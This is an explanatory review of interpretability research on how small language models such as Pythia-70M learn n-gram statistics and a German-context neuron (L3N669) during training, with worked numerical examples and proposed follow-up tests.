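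### Why a German phrase might need a German signal

It is not obvious why a phrase like "Damen und Herren" should depend on a context neuron. "Damen und" hardly ever occurs in English text, unlike "die", so the first two tokens already identify the language and a German signal seems to add nothing.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the signal reduces interference from superposition, because requiring a German context would suppress false responses to text in other languages.

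For example, suppose a later ReLU neuron receives an input of 2 from a full match with the beginning of a trigram, and 1.5 from an unrelated English phrase that shares some directions in the residual stream. With a bias of −1, its activation is 1 on the trigram and 0.5 on the English phrase, which is a false response. Now suppose that L3N669 adds 1 to the neuron's input in German text and 0 in English text, and that the bias is −2.

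| | Trigram in German | English lookalike | Trigram with L3N669 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No German signal, bias −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | not applicable |
| German signal, bias −2 | 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 | 1.5 − 2 → 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The neuron responds to the trigram equally in both versions, but the second removes the false response. The second version also makes the response to the trigram depend on L3N669, since the full trigram can no longer activate the neuron without L3N669. Ablating L3N669 would then harm the prediction even though the German signal had not improved it.

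This remains a hypothesis. If it is correct, fixing L3N669 at its German average should make later neurons that respond to the selected trigrams activate on more English text, and should raise the loss on English. Comparing the residual-stream representations of the English phrases that activate these neurons with those of the German trigrams would show whether they are similar.

### Random German words as context

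Quirke and colleagues filtered their set of trigrams by testing them after 20 random tokens from the 100 most frequent German tokens. In natural text, a trigram usually follows grammatical German about some topic.

These prompts have no grammar except by chance, and frequent tokens such as articles and conjunctions reveal little about a topic. A trigram that passes therefore needs no more than twenty scattered German tokens before it, about the length of a sentence in ordinary prose, and they don't have to form a grammatical sentence.

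If fixing L3N669 at its English average raises the loss after a random prompt, its normal activation there must differ from that average. The neuron must therefore be able to respond to German words in random order. The first-layer neurons that Gibson found in GPT-2 Small have this property too.

However, German is easy to detect in these prompts, because they contain 20 very frequent German words, which are probably among the strongest evidence for the language. Fewer or rarer words might not be enough to activate the neuron. The trigram's own first two tokens may also help activate it. Placing the same trigrams after 20 frequent English tokens would help separate their effect from that of the preceding text. If the model still predicted a trigram almost as well, the preceding text would matter little, even if L3N669 mattered a lot.

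English prompts would also allow a test of whether the neuron's German value is sufficient, since ablation shows only that the model does worse without it. One could fix L3N669 at its German average after an English prompt and see whether the prediction recovers. If it did, the neuron would supply most of what the circuit needs from the context; otherwise, later layers would also have to be using other information about the language.

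### Replication and evidence from larger models

The evidence for contextual n-grams comes from one small model, one pair of languages and one kind of text. Parliamentary German has many set phrases, so it may contain more such trigrams than novels or web forums do. Quirke and colleagues are unsure whether L3N669 is part of any circuits other than contextual n-grams, and they suggest extending the analysis to other context neurons, larger models and models outside the Pythia suite.

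As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the trigram experiment. The ten public training runs of Pythia-70M that Belrose and colleagues mention would make this possible. One could ablate the best German neuron in each run and measure the loss on the same 189 trigrams. Those trigrams were chosen because they depend on L3N669 in a single run, so testing them in the other nine would remove much of the selection effect. The other runs might also have a similar neuron but different trigrams that depend on it.

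Later work on larger models has mostly tested the broader claim that some neurons detect a language while others are needed to process it. In LLaMA2-7B, Le and Li compared neurons selected by how often they are active in each language with neurons selected by relevance. Their relevance scores start from the model's output and distribute it backwards through the layers, so that each neuron receives a share of the credit. They then set the selected neurons to zero and gave the model multiple-choice tests in three languages. These are the results for the sets that were meant to be specific to Vietnamese:

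| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 |
| Selected by activation | 0.455 | 0.338 | 0.383 |
| Selected by relevance | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 |
| Same number at random | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.360 |

Removing the neurons selected by activation had even less effect than removing random ones, and the Vietnamese score rose slightly. Removing those selected by relevance lowered the Vietnamese score by 0.149, to the level of guessing, which is 0.25 on a test with four options. But it also lowered the English score by 0.106, so these neurons are far from specific to Vietnamese. The method did not work for Chinese, where the score fell to 0.331 without the neurons selected by relevance and to 0.317 without random ones.

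*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports a similar contrast for programming languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating Python neurons selected by their activation statistics lowered code generation performance by 7.7%, while ablating the 4,656 selected by another method, PLS, lowered it by 82.9%. Both studies agree with the finding in Pythia-70M that accurate detectors are often dispensable. But they ablate whole sets of neurons and measure overall performance, so they can't show whether particular word sequences depend on a language neuron.

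*Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) criticises Le and Li's work for covering only one model family and three languages and for lacking a null condition, although that work did include the random baseline. The 2026 paper's own results suggest another reason for caution about generalising from the German circuit to current models. In instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, it found language-selective neurons mainly in the final layers. A neuron in the last layer has no later layer to influence, so it can raise the scores of German tokens but cannot take part in a contextual n-gram as L3N669 does. If larger models do have such circuits, the neurons that supply the context must be in earlier layers than most of the language neurons this paper found.

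## How closely language models follow n-gram statistics during training

A trigram model, which uses a table of counts to predict each token from the previous two, could complete many of the German trigrams that depend on L3N669. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares language models with n-gram models more broadly, at 1,418 combinations of model and checkpoint. Early in training, every language model's predictions followed the frequencies of single words. They then moved towards bigram probabilities and later towards those of longer n-grams.

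### Peaks at successively longer n-grams

The study covers Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including the extra seeds from *PolyPythias*, and two sizes of GPT-2 trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 small models on OpenWebText, with six seeds each of a Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba is a state-space model and RWKV is a recurrent network, so both carry information forward in a running state, while a transformer attends to each earlier token.

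The researchers tested the models on English sentences from the web that do not occur in the training data. They cut off each sentence at a randomly chosen word with at least four words before it. Across 77,999 such words, they computed the correlation at each checkpoint between the log probability a model gave the word and the word's n-gram log probability, for n from 1 to 5.

The researchers counted n-grams in each model's own training corpus, using words instead of tokens because the models have different tokenizers. If a sequence never occurs in the corpus, they drop its first word, estimate the probability from the shorter sequence and multiply it by 0.4. For example, if a five-word sequence is missing but its last word follows the three words before it half the time, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. These estimates do not sum to 1 over the vocabulary, but this matters little for a correlation.

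The correlation with unigram estimates rose and peaked first. The correlation with bigram estimates peaked next, followed by those with longer n-grams. Unigram and bigram estimates are themselves correlated, so a model that had learned only word frequencies would also show some correlation with bigrams. But word frequencies alone can't explain why the unigram correlation later fell while the correlation with longer n-grams continued to rise. In larger models, the correlations with short n-grams fell further.

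The 18 small models also made similar predictions, with pairwise correlations of 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards, even between the three architectures. However, the evidence for Mamba and RWKV is limited to models with at most 169 million parameters and about 2 billion tokens of training.

### What the 98% measures

In a second experiment, Michaelov and colleagues used three quantities together to predict the logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word. Two were the logarithms of the word's unigram and 5-gram estimates. The third was the word's similarity in meaning to the preceding words, which they measured by comparing the word's embedding with an average of the embeddings before it. They fitted a linear regression at each checkpoint:

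$$\log P_{\text{model}} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log P_{\text{1-gram}} + \beta_5 \log P_{\text{5-gram}} + \beta_s \,\text{similarity}$$

The regression explained between 86% and 98% of the variance at each model's best-fitting checkpoint, which came when the influence of unigram frequency peaked. At that checkpoint, the model with the 98% fit had therefore learned little beyond how common each word is. The fit then dropped sharply before levelling off, but stayed above 50% even in the largest models.

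These percentages are easier to compare in bits. Suppose the log-probabilities that a model gives to different words have a standard deviation of 3 bits. If the regression explains 98% of the variance, its typical error is 3 × √0.02, or about 0.4 bits. At 50%, the typical error is about 2.1 bits, which means the regression's estimate of a word's probability is typically off by a factor of more than four. The three quantities still explain much of a mature model's predictions, but a large part of the remaining variation could depend on other things, such as the kind of text.

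The coefficients went through three phases. In the first, the unigram coefficient rose steeply while the 5-gram coefficient fell slightly below zero. In the second, the unigram coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose. In the third, both changed more slowly. The results were nearly the same with other random seeds, on 39,474 held-out words, and with n-gram counts from the other training corpus.

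Because the unigram coefficient never fell to zero, Michaelov and colleagues conclude that even mature models give common words more probability than their 5-gram estimates warrant. This may not be a fault, since counts of rare long sequences are unreliable and a well-smoothed n-gram model also mixes in unigram frequencies to compensate. Repeating the regression with such a model in place of the 5-gram estimates would show whether any excess remains.

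The coefficient for similarity also remained positive, which suggests that the models use earlier words in ways that the 5-gram estimates miss. But each test item was part of a single English sentence, so the experiment does not show how the models' predictions depend on a passage's language or genre.

### The steps at which the peaks fall

Michaelov and colleagues tested Pythia at checkpoints whose step numbers roughly double each time, so the timing of a peak is known only to within a factor of about two. For Pythia models with at least 70 million parameters, the regression explains at least half the variance at every tested step after 32. Since the fit is best at the unigram peak, that peak probably falls at step 64 or later.

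Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, isolated a small set of weights in Pythia-1B that predicts bigrams. These weights predicted bigrams best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigram probabilities. The full model therefore came closest at about step 2,000 or earlier.

Belrose and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by generating artificial text from unigram and bigram models of the Pile and measuring Pythia's loss on it. Unigram text consists of tokens drawn independently at their usual frequencies. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before. A language model that has learned only these statistics should have a low loss on such text, while one that has learned to predict grammatical sentences should have a higher loss. The loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first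 on unigram text and then on bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000 before falling again.

The second fall has a different cause. After step 8,000, Pythia-12B's loss on bigram text decreased from the beginning of a sequence to its end, which indicates that the model was picking up the bigram statistics from the sequence itself (in-context learning). Low loss on bigram text late in training therefore doesn't show that the model has gone back to predicting ordinary text from bigrams.

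| Step | Tokens so far | Observation in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| 64–256 | 0.13–0.54 billion | Loss on unigram and bigram text reaches its first low point |
| About 1,000 | 2.1 billion | That loss reaches a high point and begins to fall again |
| About 2,000 or earlier | up to 4.2 billion | Predictions of the 1B model are closest to bigram probabilities |
| About 4,000 | 8.4 billion | A small set of weights in the 1B model predicts bigrams best |
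| After 8,000 | 16.8 billion | The 12B model learns bigram text in context |

The early low points fall within the learning-rate warm-up, which ends at step 1,430. To test whether the warm-up caused them, Belrose and colleagues trained versions of the 14M and 70M models with a warm-up ten times as long. Neither the longer warm-up nor a different random seed consistently changed the shape of the curves.

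The exact training step at which each phase begins depends on the model. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models entered them later. The number of training tokens doesn't explain the timing either. The models trained on OpenWebText processed a quarter as many tokens per step as Pythia, yet they generally reached each phase in fewer steps.

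Belrose and colleagues suggest that larger models retain n-gram statistics better, because in smaller models the loss on the artificial text tended to rise again late in training. Michaelov and colleagues found that on ordinary sentences, larger models move further away from short n-grams. These findings can both be true, since a large model may be able to recognise bigram text and predict it accordingly, while using more information than bigrams provide on other text.

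### Earlier evidence and the n-gram rules

Researchers had seen the first two phases before Pythia existed. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained two transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, and two recurrent networks. They measured how far each model's predictions *Q* were from a reference distribution *P* by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

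This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode tokens that follow *P* when using *Q* to predict them. It is zero when *P* and *Q* are identical.

In all four models, the divergence from the unigram distribution fell and then rose. The divergence from the bigram distribution kept falling for longer before it also rose. For the rare word "lollipop", the recurrent model's loss moved towards the value that unigram frequencies would give, even though this was worse than random guessing. This shows that the models had learned frequencies and were not just improving at every word. Training lowered the probabilities of rare words before the model had learned when to expect them.

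Nguyen (2024) asked whether some rule based on n-gram counts could reproduce a model's most probable next token. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the best rules agreed with the model on 68% to 79% of tokens, depending on the dataset and how Nguyen chose the rule. The rules combine n-grams from the training data, and the best rule can differ from one token to the next.

This freedom makes the percentage hard to interpret. Suppose each of five rules independently agrees with the model on a random 20% of tokens. At least one of them then agrees on 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of tokens. Real rules overlap much more, but the example shows why a good match from a freely chosen rule differs from a prediction made in advance. Prediction would also require knowing which rule applies at each position. That could depend partly on the kind of text, since different rules may suit German and English.

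### Why training can pause at shorter n-grams

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for phases of this kind. Each training sequence in the paper comes from a different, randomly drawn n-gram model, so a fixed table of counts wouldn't help, and the transformer has to count within the sequence.

A k-gram estimator predicts the next token by finding every earlier place in the sequence where the last k−1 tokens also appear and counting what came next. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the earlier A's were followed by B twice and C once, so the bigram estimator gives B a probability of 2/3. The trigram estimator uses earlier occurrences of "B A" instead. The only one was followed by C, so it gives C a probability of 1.

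Varre and colleagues prove that if the data come from an n-gram model, then for each k below n, some setting of the weights implements the k-gram estimator and has a loss gradient of almost zero. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and training adjusts the weights in proportion to it (or to running averages of it). Training therefore slows almost to a halt near such a setting, called a near-stationary point, even though a better predictor exists.

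Their argument starts from a formula for the gradient. For a weight θ, it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y \big(p_\theta(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x)\big)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

where *x* is the sequence so far, *p* is the true distribution of the next token and $p_\theta$ is the model's prediction. The first factor is the model's error, and the second is the effect of the weight on the prediction. If that effect depends only on the last k−1 tokens, one can average the errors over all sequences that share those tokens. A correct k-gram predictor has an average error of zero in each such group, so the gradient vanishes.

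Suppose that A follows X half the time and Y the other half. The token after A is B with probability 0.9 if X came before A, and with probability 0.1 if Y did. Otherwise it is C. A predictor that looks only at A gives B a probability of 0.5, which is 0.4 too low after X and 0.4 too high after Y. If a weight raises the probability of B equally in both cases, its gradients from the two cases cancel, so it does not change.

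To do better, the model has to use the token before A. It needs an attention head that fetches that token, with strength *a*, and later weights that use it, with strength *b*. Let the predicted probability of B be 0.5 + ab after X and 0.5 − ab after Y. If both strengths are zero, changing only one of them doesn't change the prediction, so the gradient is zero for both. The same is true of the construction in the proof, because the unused heads output zero and the second layer ignores their part of the stream.

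If both strengths start at 0.01, they grow exponentially at first because the push on each is proportional to the other. Growth from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the loss by only about 0.02 bits. Further growth to the best value, about 0.63, lowers it by another 0.51 bits, and with ordinary gradient descent most of this second drop takes about as long as the first. The loss curve therefore looks flat for a while and then falls steeply. The theorem covers only the near-stationary points, not how training moves between them.

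Varre and colleagues observed such steps in a transformer trained on trigram sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens. Its two first-layer heads initially attended to all earlier tokens equally. During the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the model behaved like a bigram estimator. One of the heads then switched to the token before that, and the loss fell to the level of a trigram estimator.

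The theorem holds exactly only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. Its transformer has two attention layers and no MLPs, and the token embeddings and several other parts are fixed. The theorem also concerns counts within a sequence, while the Pythia results concern counts over a whole training corpus. Natural text contains huge numbers of n-grams with very different frequencies. If a model learns them at different times, the individual jumps may add up to a smooth curve, which would fit the gradual peaks in Pythia. The theorem is therefore a plausible explanation of why short n-grams come first, but it has not been shown to apply to the training of full-sized language models.

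### Parts of the model that predict n-grams

These results describe models' predictions but don't show where in the model those predictions arise. Chang and Bergen searched trained models for a bigram subnetwork, a subset of weights that predicts bigrams when the other weights are set to zero. They did not zero any embeddings, unembeddings or normalization parameters.

They left the weights unchanged and trained a mask, which holds one number between 0 and 1 for each weight. The training minimized

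$$\text{cross-entropy}(P_{\text{bigram}},\ \text{masked model}) + \lambda \times \text{average mask value}$$

The first term rewards predictions close to the bigram distribution, and the second rewards using few weights. The mask function changed gradually during this process, pushing every value towards 0 or 1, so that each weight ended up either in or out of the subnetwork.

The table shows how well the losses on individual tokens correlated with those of a bigram model, for the best subnetwork and for the full model:

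| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.737 | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.632 |
| Best bigram subnetwork | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.983 | 0.987 |

The correlation stopped improving once the subnetwork had roughly 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia-1B, just 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough for a correlation of 0.959. Pythia-70M has only about 19 million weights outside its embeddings, so a subnetwork of 10 million would contain about half of those weights.

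More of the subnetwork's weights were in the first MLP layer than in any other part of the model. This makes sense in Pythia, where that layer receives only the current token, which is all a bigram prediction requires. Bigram prediction also became less compact as training went on. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork of 500,000 weights reached a correlation of about 0.95 at step 4,000, but only 0.92 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that some of the weights had taken on other functions by then.

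One reason for caution is that searching for a mask is itself a form of training, so it can create bigram predictions in a network that never learned any. Chang and Bergen also found subnetworks with high correlations in randomly initialised models, particularly when they gave these models the embeddings and unembeddings of a trained one. Ablation gave them better evidence, since removing the subnetwork from a fully trained model severely damaged its predictions. The subnetworks also often reproduced a change that happens in the full model's first layer, where the residual stream comes to resemble the next token more than the current one.

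Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. The model first learned bigrams, then longer sequences they call multigrams, which are common sequences of usually three or four tokens that may have gaps between them. It later developed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

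Wang and colleagues compared the heads by making small random changes to the weights of one head at a time and measuring how much the loss rose. A head's score is higher if its weights must be set more precisely, and they treat this score as a measure of the head's complexity. Second-layer heads that memorised many multigrams had high scores, while induction heads, which follow a simple rule, had low ones. They can't guarantee that the scores are accurate, but they have some confidence in the ranking of the heads.

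Some heads changed function during training. At step 8,500, one first-layer head was responsible for its own set of multigrams. By step 50,000, ablating it mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets, a task in which a second-layer head had specialised. Further tests showed that this second-layer head used the output of first-layer heads when one kind of bracket or quotation mark was nested inside another. An open bracket is a simple example of context because it can affect the next token long after it has left the range of a short n-gram.

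### N-grams conditioned on the kind of text

A contextual n-gram calls for a different kind of predictor. Let *y* be the next token, *x* the last few tokens and *c* the kind of text. An ordinary n-gram model estimates P(y | x), while a context-conditioned one estimates P(y | x, c), as if it had separate tables for German and English. The two are related by

$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

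The ordinary estimate combines the kinds of text, weighting each by its share of the occurrences of the tokens *x*. Even if German is rare in the corpus, it may account for many occurrences of a particular *x*.

For example, suppose 10% of the occurrences of *x* are in German text and the rest are in English. A certain continuation follows *x* with probability 0.8 in German and 0.01 in English, so the pooled estimate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.089. When the continuation occurs in German text, the pooled model has a loss of 3.49 bits. The context-conditioned model has a loss of 0.32 bits, which is 3.17 bits lower.

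That is the saving in the most favourable case, when German text continues as expected. When it continues in some other way, the pooled model does better, because it gave the expected continuation less probability. If we count only whether the expected continuation occurs, the average saving is 2.10 bits in German and 0.09 bits in English. The average over all occurrences of *x* is 0.1 × 2.10 + 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.29 bits.

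If 99.9% of the occurrences of *x* are German, the pooled estimate is 0.799, and knowing the language saves almost nothing:

| Share of *x* in German text | Pooled estimate | Saving when the continuation occurs in German | Average saving | Maximum possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.018 | 5.48 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 0.089 | 3.17 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 0.405 | 0.98 bits | 0.57 bits | 1 bit |
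| 99.9% | 0.799 | 0.001 bits | 0.002 bits | 0.01 bits |

The reduction in loss on a German continuation is largest when German is rare, but the average reduction is largest when the last tokens leave the language uncertain.

Averaged over all *x*, and with every possible next token counted separately, the saving is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the kind of text:

$$I(Y;C\mid X) = \sum_{x,c,y}P(x,c,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(y\mid x,c)}{P(y\mid x)}$$

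This is the average KL divergence of the pooled distribution from the context-conditioned one, so it can't be negative. It also can't exceed the uncertainty left about the kind of text after seeing *x*. The last column of the table gives this limit for each case. With a German share of 99.9%, the limit is about 0.01 bits, however different the two languages' continuations are.

An ideal trigram model would gain almost nothing from a German signal on phrases such as "Damen und Herren", because the first two words already identify the language. If ablating L3N669 greatly raises the loss on such a trigram, the increase measures how much the trained circuit relies on the neuron, which can be far more than the ideal model would gain.

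Conditioning on the kind of text also requires far fewer table entries than using longer n-grams. Separate tables for German and English double the number of possible entries, while moving from bigrams to trigrams multiplies it by the vocabulary size. Many of the trigrams that do occur are too rare for reliable counts.

The two strategies can be hard to tell apart from predictions alone. If "die" follows three German words, nearly all the matching sequences in the corpus are German, so a 5-gram estimate is in effect conditioned on the language. A model that used only "die" and a signal that the text is German would therefore move closer to the 5-gram estimates as the signal improved, even without learning any 5-grams. The same could happen in English with topics or genres, so part of the shift towards longer n-grams that Michaelov and colleagues found may come from models getting better at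 detecting context.

To separate the two, one could compare a model's predictions on German text with those of a pooled bigram model, a German bigram model and a pooled 5-gram model. A second test would be to fix L3N669 at its average activation on English text. If the neuron supplies the context c in P(y | x, c), the model's predictions should then move away from those of the German bigram model and towards those of the pooled bigram model.

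### N-gram predictions without n-gram neurons

A model can closely match n-gram statistics without containing n-gram neurons, or any MLP neurons. The model that Wang and colleagues studied has no MLPs, yet it learned bigrams and longer sequences. A transformer can predict bigrams with just its embedding and unembedding matrices, which map each token directly to scores for the next one. With a single attention head, it can also predict simple sequences with gaps.

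Mamba and RWKV went through the same phases as the transformers, although they process earlier words differently. This suggests that the phases result mainly from the task and the statistics of text, but it gives little information about which components produce them.

Even a perfect language model's predictions would correlate somewhat with n-gram statistics. Words that are common after a given sequence in the training corpus are usually common after it in new text, so any accurate predictor tends to give them high probabilities. The early phases of training are more informative because the models then followed unigram frequencies even where this made their predictions worse, as with "lollipop". But this is still only evidence about what a model has learned, and it doesn't show how the model's weights are arranged.

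MLP weights that predict n-grams may not form separate detectors. Chang and Bergen selected individual weights, so a neuron could have some of its weights inside the bigram subnetwork and others outside. Each neuron in the first MLP layer could respond to many tokens, and the neurons' combined output could still give the right bigram probabilities. One could test this by recording which tokens activate each neuron in the subnetwork, then ablating the neurons one at a time. If each neuron responds to only a few tokens and ablating it affects only the bigrams that begin with them, the subnetwork consists of token detectors. If each ablation slightly worsens predictions for thousands of unrelated bigrams, many neurons contribute to each prediction.

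## How the German circuit forms during training

Pythia-70M learned to complete the 189 German trigrams early in training, at first without L3N669. Quirke and colleagues found this by repeating their measurements on checkpoints from the whole training run. The neuron became a good detector of German at about the same time as the model learned the trigrams, but the model came to depend on it for completing them only later and slowly. This dependence did not visibly improve trigram prediction, and it isn't clear why it developed.

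### The order of events

Around checkpoint 10, the model's loss fell steeply on both English and German text. In the same period, the model learned almost all of the trigrams, and many of its neurons became accurate detectors of German. The loss on the trigrams then fell only slightly over the rest of training.

L3N669 had an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and improved until checkpoint 30, when it reached 0.97. But for a long time, ablating it made little difference. Fixing the neuron at its English average raised the loss on German text by 0.4% at checkpoint 20, enough to lower a probability of 0.100 to 0.099, and by over 10% at checkpoint 100. On the selected trigrams, the effect was negligible before checkpoint 30 and then grew gradually, until the ablation more than doubled their loss.

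Quirke and colleagues don't say which training steps these checkpoint numbers stand for. The numbers can't be steps themselves, because EleutherAI saved no checkpoint at step 10, 13, 20, 30 or 100. They are most likely positions, counted from zero, in the list of 154 saved checkpoints. Position 10 would then be step 512, and each later position would add about 1,000 steps. Quirke and colleagues thank TransformerLens, a software library that lets users load a checkpoint by either its index or its step number, as documented in *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module*. This makes the reading plausible but doesn't prove it.

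The numbers could also stand for thousands of steps, since the first Pythia release lacked the early checkpoints, but this seems less likely. It would put the transition at checkpoint 10 around step 10,000, but Quirke and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate warm-up contributed to this transition, and the warm-up was over by step 1,430. Pythia models had also moved beyond unigram and bigram statistics by about step 1,000, so Pythia-70M is unlikely to have learned most of its English only at step 10,000. Counting the list from one instead of zero would change little, as checkpoint 10 would then be step 256.

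| Checkpoint | Probable step | Tokens so far | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 512 | 1.07 billion | General fall in loss; the model learns almost all the trigrams; many German detectors appear |
| 13 | 3,000 | 6.3 billion | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.9 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 10.5 billion | Most of the other detectors have lost their accuracy |
| 20 | 10,000 | 21.0 billion | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German by 0.4% |
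| 30 | 20,000 | 41.9 billion | L3N669 reaches 0.97; the trigrams begin to depend on it |
| 100 | 90,000 | 188.7 billion | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German by over 10% |

### How sudden the early change was

A graph with checkpoint numbers on its horizontal axis stretches out the start of training. The first 512 steps make up 0.4% of training but fill 10 of the 153 intervals between checkpoints, or 6.5% of the axis. The early transition therefore looks more gradual than it would on an axis of training steps.

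The early and late changes differ less in duration on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the step count has the same width. If the early transition lasted from step 256 to step 1,000, it spanned about two doublings, while the rise in the ablation effect from 0.4% to over 10%, between steps 10,000 and 90,000, spanned about three. Counted in steps, the rise took over a hundred times as long. Training usually makes slower progress as it goes on, so neither scale is obviously the right one. The connection formed more gradually than its parts on both scales, but the difference looks very large only on the linear one.

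There are also too few early checkpoints to tell how abrupt the transition was. The model could have learned the trigrams within 50 steps or over several hundred, and the saved weights from steps 256, 512 and 1,000 might look the same either way. The Hugging Face user teys7007 had the same difficulty studying an early phase in which the model does worse than chance on a task about indirect objects. For *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, teys7007 therefore retrained the 160M model and saved it every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000. This gives 59 checkpoints where the original suite has six, so the German measurements could be repeated on them in much finer detail.

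### A circuit made from existing circuits

Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, meaning one made by connecting circuits that had already formed and had their own functions. One of these is the German-detection circuit ending in L3N669, which directly raised the scores of frequent German tokens. The others are the n-gram circuits, which raised the scores of suitable continuations whether or not L3N669 was active.

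In an earlier abstract, Quirke and colleagues used the term "hierarchical feature" and described the German neuron itself as forming gradually. The full paper places most of the neuron's formation in the early transition. The F1 scores are compatible with both descriptions. If the errors are spread evenly over the two languages, the probe misclassified about 10% of tokens at step 3,000 (F1 of 0.9) and about 3% at step 20,000 (F1 of 0.97). Most of the learning was therefore over by step 3,000, but the error rate still fell by about two thirds after that.

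The evidence that the model connected two *existing* circuits is less direct. The trigram loss shows that the early model could predict the trigrams, but not which components it used. The late-layer components that depend on L3N669 at the end of training may be the same ones that predicted the trigrams at step 512, having since gained an input from the German neuron. Or they may have developed later and gradually replaced an older mechanism, such as one based on attention. The trigram loss could stay level in either case. Ablating the components of layers 4 and 5 separately at several checkpoints could distinguish the two cases by showing whether the same components matter for the same trigrams throughout.

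It is also uncertain what grew between steps 10,000 and 90,000. For a small effect, the increase in loss from ablating the neuron is roughly a product of three factors:

$$\Delta L \approx \left(\bar a_{\text{German}} - \bar a_{\text{English}}\right) \times \lVert w^{\text{out}} \rVert \times s$$

The first factor is the difference between the neuron's average activations on German and English, the second is the length of its output weights, and *s* is the increase in loss per unit of signal removed from the stream. Only *s* measures how much the rest of the model relies on the signal. The rise from 0.4% to 10% is 25-fold, which is what would result if each factor had grown just under threefold.

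The F1 score doesn't measure any of these sizes. A neuron that activates at 0.2 on every German token and 0 on every English token has a perfect F1, and so does one that activates at 3 and 0. The effect may therefore have grown because later layers learned to use L3N669, as Quirke and colleagues conclude, or partly because the neuron's signal became stronger. One could test this by increasing the neuron's German signal at step 10,000 to its final size and measuring how strongly neurons in later layers respond. A strong response would mean that the connection already existed and only needed a stronger input.

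### Jumps hidden in an average

A circuit that forms slowly seems to contradict the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues (2023). In Quirke and colleagues' description of this model, many abilities develop in rapid transitions, and an ability that seems to develop gradually is the sum of smaller abilities that each develop abruptly.

The main curves for the trigrams are averages or medians over the whole set, and an average can rise smoothly even if its parts don't. Suppose each of the 189 trigrams came to depend on L3N669 in a single jump, at a random time between step 20,000 and the end of training. About 1.5 trigrams would switch between consecutive checkpoints, and the average dependence would rise steadily. The quantization model predicts that gradual changes are made up of many separate jumps like these. A separate curve for each trigram would show whether its dependence rises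 suddenly or gradually. There are more than 120 public checkpoints after step 20,000, which is enough to tell the difference.

Quirke and colleagues think the German circuit complicates the quantization model, but they don't claim that it refutes it. An ability that appears suddenly should lower the loss at that point. The connection between L3N669 and the trigrams did not noticeably lower the trigram loss, so the language model may instead have been rearranging how it does something it could already do. They suggest that there may be no reason for such rearrangements to be sudden. If so, the quantization model could be right about abilities but not apply to this circuit.

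### What the learning rate may explain

Quirke and colleagues also note that the early transition coincides with the warm-up, so it may reflect the training schedule rather than how models learn German.

A change that would happen at an even pace under a constant learning rate could accelerate during the warm-up and look more like a sudden transition. The sum of the learning rates over all steps so far is a rough measure of how far the weights can have moved. During a linear warm-up that ends at step 1,430, this sum at step *t* is about $t^2/(2 \times 1430)$, in units of one step at the peak rate. It is about 23 at step 256, 92 at step 512 and 350 at step 1,000, so each doubling of the step count roughly quadruples it.

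The learning rate schedule has the opposite effect later in training. Between steps 20,000 and 90,000, the learning rate falls from about 0.00096 to 0.0004, so the same amount of change takes more and more steps. The schedule may therefore partly explain why the early transition is sudden and the later connection is gradual.

The versions of Pythia-70M that Belrose and colleagues trained with a warm-up ten times as long could help show what determines when the transition happens. If it depends on how many tokens the model has processed, it should still happen near step 512. If it depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, it should move to about step 1,600, because that sum grows with the square of the step count during warm-up, so reaching the same sum takes about √10 times as many steps. If it depends on reaching a particular learning rate, it should move to about step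 5,100. The longer warm-up had no consistent effect on their loss curves for artificial text, which is some evidence against the learning-rate schedule being the whole explanation, but those curves don't measure German detectors or trigrams.

The model acquired most of its general ability to predict text in the same period, so the cause of the transition was not specific to German. The trigrams and the German detectors may have appeared together only because the model was learning nearly everything else at that time too.

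### 229 detectors, most of them temporary

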